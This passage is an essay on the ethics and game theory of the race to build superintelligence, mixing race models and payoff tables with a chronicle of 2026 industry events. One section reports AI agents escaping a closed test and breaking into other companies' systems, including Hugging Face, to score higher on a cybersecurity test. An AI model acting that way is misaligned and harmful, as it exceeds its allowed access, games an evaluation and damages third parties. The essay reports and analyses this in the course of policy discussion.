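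The rival may also be slower. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, a one-month delay lowers a 20% risk by about 0.17 percentage points, which saves about 14 million expected lives. About five million people would die of other causes during that month, so the delay would be worthwhile even if superintelligence could have saved them all. At a 5% risk, the delay would save only about 3.5 million expected lives, so it would not be worthwhile in that case.

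Other people may follow the leader's example. If a public halt had a 1% chance of leading to a joint pause that cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, it would save another eight million lives in expectation. But the example could also have no effect, while competitors took the company's customers and staff. Past cases in which companies and governments held back are better evidence than either guess.

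A harder problem is that every member of a group can use the excuse truthfully. If five companies are equally advanced, each can say that the other four would carry on, and all five then build something they could have stopped together. Each could still offer to stop if the others did, and would lose little by offering if they refused. A company that kept building while the rest paused could also be accused of unfairness. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes on Glover, argues that failing to do one's part can be unfair even when it makes no difference to the outcome.

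### The safer developer

Some developers make a stronger claim, that someone else would build superintelligence less safely. Imagine a developer who puts the extinction probability at 15% if it leads and at 30% if a rival leads. If joining the race guaranteed that it would lead, joining would save 1.2 billion expected lives. With a one in three chance of leading, joining would lower the total risk from 30% to 25% (⅓ × 15% + ⅔ × 30%), which would still save 400 million. If these numbers are right and joining changes nothing else, staying out of the race would be a terrible mistake.

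Some critics reject the calculation on principle. They say that if several people are planning to murder Bob, nobody else may murder him first, even by a less reliable method. Defenders compare the developer to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. Neither comparison fits well, because the developer, unlike a murderer, does not intend to kill anyone and, unlike a surgeon, does not have the consent of those at risk.

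Comparing a 15% risk if the developer leads with a 30% risk if a rival does is also not enough, because the developer's entry can itself raise the risk. A new company brings money and talent into the field, publishes ideas that competitors copy, and gives them a reason to hurry. Suppose its entry raises the risk by the same amount whoever wins. A developer with a one in three chance of leading then does more harm than good if it adds more than five percentage points. With a one in five chance, the limit is three points. The developer may also lower its rivals' risk by sharing safety research or supporting regulation, and the calculation should include that too.

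A developer may also be wrong that its own risk is 15%. Suppose five developers each believe that their own risk is 15% and everyone else's is 30%. At least four of them must be mistaken. If the true figure is 25% for all five, the risk is the same whoever wins, and pressure to hurry only does harm. A race that added three percentage points to the risk would add 240 million expected deaths, even though every founder believed they were saving people. Saunders thinks some Western companies would be more responsible than others, but that the size of the difference is uncertain and could change over time. A developer's opinion of its own caution is poor evidence of that difference, because people who thought themselves careless would be less likely to start a company in order to reduce the risk.

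The most serious omission is often the option of stopping. Suppose the risk is 25% if the developer joins the race, 30% if it stays out and the others continue, and 5% if all developers agree to delay. Staying out and campaigning for that delay would match the risk of joining if the campaign had a 20% chance of success (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%). The developer might think, perhaps rightly, that its chance was far lower, or that governments would listen more to a leading company. But if it believes governments would listen more to a leading company, it should be using its position to ask for the delay.

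Saunders would judge such a company partly by whether it has seriously tried the alternatives, even ones it expects to fail. He also wants companies to write down in advance when they would leave the race, and to check how close their rivals are. He thinks the Manhattan Project's leaders could have learned sooner that Germany was not close to a bomb. A company could leave the race without shutting down if it stopped trying to make its models more intelligent and worked on making them reliable.

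Governments can use the safer-developer argument too. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should stay well ahead of China, partly so that it could use some of its lead to work on alignment. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a lead makes superintelligence safer only if the leading government wants to use the lead for safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. A lead may also be hard to keep. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that the leading companies cannot currently prevent a determined state from stealing their models.

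### Why the most optimistic developer decides

A group of developers can make a fatal mistake even if none of them is greedy or hostile. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each start a project without the others' agreement. If the project is harmful and each person has a probability m of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is

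1 − (1 − m)ᴺ.

If five developers each independently have a 10% chance of misjudging a fatal project as safe, the chance that at least one proceeds is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). With ten developers it is 65%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In 1859 many people could have released rabbits in Australia, but one landowner who thought a few would do little harm was enough to start a plague.

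Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the idea comes from auctions. The winning bidder often pays too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to become more accurate, but its highest estimate becomes more exaggerated. If anyone can go ahead alone, the decision to build superintelligence depends on the highest estimate.

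In this example, the optimist can rarely say that someone else would have built the system anyway. When at least one of the five developers proceeds, there is an 80% chance that only one does, and that developer's choice alone decides whether the system is built. The other four were careful, but they could not prevent the disaster by refusing to build.

The 41% depends on the developers making their mistakes independently. But they read the same research and hire from the same universities, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance would be only 10%. There may also be many more than five decision-makers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at general AI. If each had an independent 1% chance of launching a fatal system, there would be a just over 50% chance that at least one would, though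 most of those projects had no realistic prospect of building superintelligence.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each person judge the project as if they were the most optimistic member of the group, because their decision matters only if the others have held back. In one example, someone deciding alone should act whenever the project's estimated value is above zero. With four people, each should act only if their estimate exceeds zero by at least the size of a typical error. A developer about to launch should likewise ask why others with similar evidence have not launched.

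They also suggest a majority vote among those able to carry out the project, but point out that this could exclude people who are unable to do so only because they thought it was a bad idea and stopped working toward it. A vote among the leading AI companies would leave out everyone who had refused to start an AI company for fear of extinction, as well as the billions of people who would bear the risk.

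The curse can also block a good project that needs everyone's agreement. In Norse myth, the god Baldr stayed in the underworld because a single giantess refused to weep for him. A pause that required all five developers to agree would fail if even one wrongly judged it harmful. If each has a 10% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is again 41%.

Acting alone has often turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would probably have opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their rule might not have improved history overall, though they suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession against them. For superintelligence, a stronger defense of the rule is that the United States could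 have recovered if Ellsberg had been wrong, whereas nobody could recover from extinction.

### A model of the race

Competition gives people another reason to take risks knowingly. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

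A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, the team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's success. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by d/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so all the teams settle on that level, or on full safety if the formula gives more than 1. At μ = 2 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams take every precaution, while five teams choose a safety of 0.4 and cause a disaster 60% of the time.

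The table gives the chance of disaster at μ = 2, where differences in ability can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

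With full enmity, a third team adds between 11 and 33 percentage points to the risk, far more than the five points the safer developer could justify adding. However, the model assumes the third team is no more careful by nature than the other two, so it does not rule out that an unusually careful entrant could help.

Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own ability, only the less able teams take risks, and a larger field makes it less likely that the winner is one of them. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

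More surprisingly, information can increase the risk in the model. When all the teams know each other's abilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. At full enmity, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk. Saunders advises finding out how close rivals are, out of concern that companies hurry because they imagine a close race. The truth would help those companies if they turned out to be far ahead, but in the model it makes matters worse if the race really is close.

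These percentages are not forecasts. Nobody can measure μ for superintelligence, and few executives would say that a competitor's success would be as bad as everyone's death. But lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model, and leaders can influence enmity by merging projects or sharing discoveries.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Players also responded to what their opponent had done before, and their appetite for risk alone did not explain their choices. Real leaders might be more careful, since players in a game are not risking their lives.

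### Whether each would stop if the other did

People who think a race is inevitable usually have in mind the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both race than if neither does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, then revise them because victory may not bring lasting dominance and a race would be more dangerous than supporters admit. Katzke and Futerman (2025) go further in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were sure that the other would too.

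| Payoff to a side when | Supporters of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are only illustrations, but their ranking matters. In the first column, racing scores higher whether the other side holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). In the last column, a side that is sure the other will hold back would score 8 points less by racing than by holding back too.

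Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, a country that is certain its rival will hold back does equally well by racing or holding back, so even slight doubt would favor racing. Their case for restraint therefore also depends on the claim that a country makes its rival less likely to race by not racing itself. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

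In Katzke and Futerman's version, a side can do better by holding back even if it doubts that the other will. If it puts the probability that the other will hold back at q, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better once q is above about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, q would have to be above 50%. The low 11% threshold is why they think treaty inspections could work without being perfect, especially since the huge data centers that such a project now needs would be hard to hide.

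Which game two states are playing depends on what they believe about the danger. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each either pause or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both consider a catastrophe bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If neither does, both race, and the prisoner's dilemma is one version of this case. Between these cases, each may be willing to pause only if the other does, or the leading state may pause while the other races to catch up. A pause is easier to sustain when winning brings less advantage, or when the states are less certain that superintelligence is possible.

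At a 15% risk of catastrophe, even a state that was sure to win would be better off if nobody built superintelligence, provided it thought catastrophe was more than 5.7 times as bad as victory was good (0.85/0.15). Most people would surely consider extinction worse than that. But the two sides face a trust dilemma only if both leaders take the danger seriously. A leader who agrees with LeCun that the risk is below 0.01% would still want to race, however much the two sides trusted each other.

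Leaders may also rank the outcomes differently from the people they endanger. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, with human survival at stake. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, and considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control. From a purely national point of view, America should build. But if a Chinese system carried the same 10% risk of killing everyone, humanity's extinction risk would be 2% with America holding back and 10% with America building, a difference of 640 million expected deaths.

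It isn't clear that China is racing toward superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of it in China's public statements or actions, and trace most of the talk of a race to American sources, particularly the technology industry. They warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that a race has begun. Leaders who say a rival will build superintelligence anyway can therefore make that more likely.

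They could also make the opposite more likely. On Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a government should race if it thinks its rival has a 10% chance of holding back, but should hold back itself if it thinks the chance is 12%. A leader who made a credible offer to stop might raise the other side's estimate by that much. If both then stopped for long enough to halve a 20% risk of extinction, the offer would have saved 800 million expected lives. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same offer would achieve nothing unless it came with penalties that made racing less attractive.

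## What company and political leaders have been able to change

When a president or dictator dies of a heart attack, someone else takes over at a moment nobody chose, so such deaths are a natural experiment on whether it matters who is in charge. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations because a country's troubles might have provoked them. For each death, they compared economic growth in the five years before and after.

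Changes in growth around these deaths had a 31% higher variance than changes at other times. If leaders made no difference, a result this strong would turn up about 6% of the time on one of Jones and Olken's tests and 2% on the other. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, enough to make a country about 16% richer after a decade. Growth was as likely to fall as to rise, since some successors were worse. In China it averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards.

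The effect came from autocrats, especially those who ruled without political parties. The deaths of the 22 democratic leaders made no detectable difference. Jones and Olken conclude that leaders matter where other institutions are too weak to restrain them. Identifying which leaders matter is much harder. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth.

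These studies compare a leader with the person who would otherwise have had the job, which is the right comparison for premise 5. But national leaders are an imperfect guide to chief executives. If a more cautious person took over OpenAI, the company might act very differently while its competitors carried on as before, so the extinction probability, p, might hardly change. Chief executives also depend on investors and on employees, who can leave more easily than citizens can emigrate. The decision to race for superintelligence is also partly a security decision, and Jones and Olken found no unusual change in armed conflict after leaders died, though wars were too rare for a good test.

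### How one company became four

The history of the leading AI companies is stronger evidence that individuals can change the course of AI, though not necessarily for the better. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Elon Musk, an early DeepMind investor, did not trust Google with AI. In 2015 he, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit counterweight.

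Distrust of whoever was in charge helped turn one leading company into four. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. Dario Amodei, an OpenAI vice president, left later and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 to build safer and more trusted models, as Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*. Musk, by then a bitter critic of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023.

In most of the race models described earlier, more competitors mean more risk. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not opened it to the public. OpenAI's founders affected when the world got chatbots and how much their rivals hurried afterwards, but they did not determine whether it got them, because Google would probably have released something similar eventually.

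Anthropic's effect is harder to judge. Its founding added a strong competitor, but it also put Amodei, who now asks the whole industry to slow down, at the head of a leading company. To know whether founding Anthropic lowered p, we would have to know what he could have achieved by staying at OpenAI.

### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had clear legal authority to dismiss him. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

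The board did not present the dismissal as a way of reducing extinction risk, so the episode was not a failed attempt to stop superintelligence. But it showed that legal control of an AI company gives a board little power if the staff can leave and work elsewhere. The staff might have revolted in the same way against a chief executive who tried to end OpenAI's work on superintelligence.

If nine in ten employees can restore a chief executive in less than a week, a similar share could probably also refuse to train a dangerous model.

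### A call for a brake

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a coordinated way to pause. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told CNN that he felt as if he were in a car with a gas pedal and no brake, Quartz (2026) reported. The immediate worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software.

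Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called for the option to slow down or pause AI development, though some headlines described it as a call for a global pause. It said the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that a company that paused alone would only change who was in front. A useful pause would need several companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

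Checking would be difficult. Anthropic considers training runs much easier to hide than missile silos, while Katzke and Futerman thought the huge data centers would be hard for inspectors to miss. Both can be right, because an inspector may easily find a data center but not be able to tell what its computers are doing.

Anthropic gave up almost nothing by making the offer, because its condition might never be met. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. When each side would stop if it trusted the other, such an offer can still be useful, but only if the other side believes it.

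### The break-in and the petition

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A chief executive can hardly stop an attack by the company's own AI agents if the company has not noticed it.

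Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The company also shut off its researchers' access to the unreleased model involved. The pause must have been partial or brief, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and announced five days later that a more powerful model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. It later reported that it had again halted training and testing of its most capable models in September. The company said this halt had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to A News.

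A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both their companies endorsed it. The petition had 1,224 signatures at first, and Willison later put the number at 1,324.

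According to a count quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed on the first evening, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. Senior researchers were more likely to sign than employees overall, but these shares are far below the nine in ten who brought Altman back. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, was notably missing.

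The petition attracted so many prominent names partly because it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that it was "softpedaling". The petition opened by saying that a dramatically better future was "not guaranteed", and he thought the authorities would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. The defense is that governments need years to prepare for a pause, so a request for preparation may achieve more than a demand for a halt that few insiders would sign.

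### September

Pressure on the companies rose quickly in early September. On September 4, the New York State Assembly (2026) published an appeal in which the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked developers to agree immediately on a common pace. Two days later, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 150 million views, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

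That week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down, perhaps with others, though some might refuse. In 2023 he had publicly rejected an open letter calling for a pause, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026).

On September 12, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). He also proposed that the US government consider antitrust waivers so that American developers could set safety standards together, and that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments so that Chinese companies would not speed up while American ones held back. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access without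 waiting for anyone else.

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Two days later Altman explained that pacing meant progressing more slowly than was possible, not stopping. He thought companies should do what they could themselves before turning to governments for international coordination (the posts are in Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026)).

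Coxon's resignation probably did not cause the two chief executives to change their tone, though it came just before they did. The lawmakers and Pachocki had already spoken, OpenAI had already paused some training, and Altman had told White House officials in July that the pace might need to slow. The resignation probably brought the announcements forward and made them harder to take back, which may still matter a good deal.

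The most concrete result is that outside evaluators can see much better what is happening at one leading company, Anthropic. METR's researchers reviewed its internal data and interviewed its staff, and found in November that its progress had roughly doubled in speed. Two months earlier, the heads of three leading companies, including Anthropic, had agreed on the need to slow down.

Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. How much depends on what researchers do with the time. If safety progress removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, two years would lower a 20% risk to about 16%. That would save about 300 million lives in expectation, but it is not a great reduction in the risk. If safety progress removes half the remaining risk each year, two years would lower it to 5%.

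### Six weeks

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and use the time to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay a substantial concession because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

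Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, is scornful of Anthropic's delay because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and the company alone decides when it has done enough. Anthropic's October share prospectus had also mentioned a delay of more than a month. The critic accepts that Anthropic postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. But the company had released new models on September 22 and November 9, so customers lost nothing they had been expecting that autumn.

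Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but funds that track a stock index also had to buy them, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. An earlier decision may have hurt the company more. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

The value of a six-week delay depends on the competition. On the same assumptions as the earlier example of a one-month delay at a 20% risk, postponing the arrival of superintelligence by six weeks would save about 19 million lives in expectation. But if a rival were two weeks behind, the delay would postpone superintelligence by only two weeks, saving about 6 million lives. If a rival were already ahead, the delay might not postpone it at all.

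Six weeks is also short compared with the time Anthropic saves by working faster. At twice its former speed, Anthropic makes what used to be a year's progress in 26 weeks. Even if the delay held up all its work, which it does not, that progress would take 32 weeks.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. He wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The legal requirement would matter far more than Anthropic's voluntary wait, since no competitor could use the delay to get ahead.

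### Limits on superintelligence

On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that preventing superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. But Altman and Brockman have since written that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its future. Nothing yet obliges OpenAI to act on that statement, but Altman will now find it harder to argue that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone decides.

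To compare models, they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI published its progress on this measure even though competitors could learn from it, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit based on it would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well and can make it much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

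Kaplan's objection is serious, because a limit that companies can get around might make development less predictable without slowing it. Still, two bitter competitors exchanged sensitive figures within a week, which suggests that rivalry does not rule out all cooperation.

### Whether five people could arrange a stop

Some people who fear extinction are baffled that there is no agreement to stop, and think the leaders have not seriously tried to reach one. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all called AI extremely dangerous. They are rich and well connected, and they have made careers of doing what others thought impossible. Hassabis was also on a world champion team at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. On this view, if the four decided to stop together, they could probably persuade their colleagues and work out how to check on each other. They would also need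 China's leader, Xi Jinping, to agree, but he might be willing to discuss a danger to China.

The argument gets some support from September, when the heads of three rival companies endorsed slowing down on the same day. This suggests they can agree on at least the general idea, but a stop would require much more. There are several explanations for why one has not happened.

Most of these leaders depend on investors and employees who support them in order to build AI, and who could withdraw that support if they stopped. Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 depended on people who wanted the company to continue. Hassabis no longer runs DeepMind day to day, so the four company leaders would now also need Sundar Pichai's agreement to stop. Amodei is more secure, since Anthropic's founders jointly control a narrow majority of votes on key matters, but they cannot make anyone buy the company's shares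 or work there. Musk has the most control over his company, but he also needs other people's capital. Xi's position depends less on AI than that of any of the others.

A chief executive whose power depends on backers might be unable to shut the company down, but that dependence is a weaker excuse for not slowing down. Altman halted training at least once and kept his job, and Anthropic's investors accepted a six-week delay. Leaders can learn how much restraint their backers would tolerate only by trying more of it.

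Another explanation is that chief executives only partly control their companies. Thousands of people have plans, budgets and bonuses that depend on the next model, and a chief executive cannot supervise them all. The leaders may also be unlikely to stop because they reached the top through an unusual devotion to building things, or they may not quite believe their own warnings. Musk also has one reason to avoid a deal with Altman on safe AI, which is that they already tried one when they co-founded OpenAI.

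The law is also an obstacle. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Whatever the courts decide, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage detailed talks. A company could still slow down by itself, and the suit would not apply if Congress ordered every developer to wait.

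### "The Chinese won't pause"

In the early summer of 2026, President Trump's administration held back GPT-5.6 and two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to suspend its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. The companies could still train new models, but these restrictions on using finished ones took effect much faster than any agreement among the companies has.

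The administration does not want to go further. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Bessent was predicting how China would respond to an offer, but Rendall and colleagues found little sign that China is racing toward superintelligence. A government could test his prediction by offering a short, verified pause and seeing whether China accepted.

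The United States and China have agreed on one narrow point. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose founder used to work at OpenAI, wants the two countries to agree on a verified slowdown that would put off superintelligence until 2040. A slowdown would need inspections and would affect some of the most valuable companies in both countries. Under the plan, companies would have to be open about nearly everything except the files that make up their models. The plan remains a proposal, and the group told Axios in *First look* that its audience was probably not going to listen.

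Amodei's argument also relies partly on China. In his November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

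Whether American companies could delay for longer depends on how far ahead they are. Amodei says they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese companies. If the lead is now six months, a six-week delay uses up a quarter of it, and the leading American companies could slow down together for a few months without falling behind China, even if China did nothing in return. If the lead is only two months, a six-week delay uses up most of it. The extra year or two that he asked for in September would use up even a twelve-month lead, so it would require China's cooperation. Competition with China is a good reason to seek an agreement before a long pause, but a weaker reason to oppose a short pause that American companies take together.

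The promise to stop if safe AI proves impossible is harder to assess. According to Hubinger, Anthropic still has no plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. Amodei may reasonably think this calls for more research rather than giving up. But someone already inclined to continue will decide when the evidence is bad enough to justify stopping, which is a good reason to let the evaluators publish their own opinion.

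### Whether the future is already written

These efforts would be pointless if nobody could change the course of technology. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue on behalf of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work, that nobody can. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way.

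Their best evidence is how often people invent the same thing independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the same process for smelting aluminum. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones with the US patent office on the same day. The Aztecs, whose ancestors had been cut off from Europe for more than 10,000 years, had irrigation, currency and cities laid out on a grid when the Spanish arrived. Once the necessary earlier inventions exist, the next one soon follows. By the company's estimate, enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

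Barnett and colleagues also address the obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that countries could turn away from nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, and that a ban on human cloning proves little because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, so many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. The US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. They think AI is like nuclear weapons and encryption, because any country that refused it would quickly fall behind.

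This is a strong argument against expecting humanity to give up superintelligence forever. But Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, which is all premise 5 requires. If safety research lowers the risk each year, the date when superintelligence arrives can determine whether anyone survives. The order of inventions also matters. A world that learns to align AI five years before building superintelligence is much safer than one that learns five years afterwards, even if both end up with the same technologies. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others.

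The comparison with nuclear weapons also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will benefit from it, as a country gains power from owning a bomb. But builders gain nothing from a superintelligence that kills everyone, so their incentive to build it depends on how likely they think that outcome is, and evidence can change their minds. Persuading most developers does not help if even one capable developer remains confident that building it is safe, which is the problem behind the unilateralist's curse.

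Independent discovery shows that a particular inventor was replaceable, but it doesn't show that a whole society was powerless. Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. It has improved at this before. Treaties and pressure from allies are part of the reason only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many others could have built them.

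The events of 2026 fit the determinist view fairly well so far. Every halt was short or partial, new models kept appearing, and progress at Anthropic sped up. When leaders explained why they would not do more, they cited competition, as Barnett and colleagues would predict. But a government kept finished models from the public for weeks, and companies postponed training that they could have started. None of these delays was long enough to make a large difference to p. They show that delay is possible, and a few months is too short to show whether a longer one would fail.

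### Leaders and the rules they work under

Some critics think it is a mistake to focus so much on chief executives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but asks why the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. In Karpf's view, nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but new technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable, and that depends on regulation. If so, changing the rules would do more than persuading one chief executive to be careful.

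The heads of the leading AI companies are very different people, yet all of them are building ever more capable models, probably because of something in their situation. People who joined to make AI safer have ended up in the same position. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race". If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

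But company heads have a lot of influence over whether the situation changes. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

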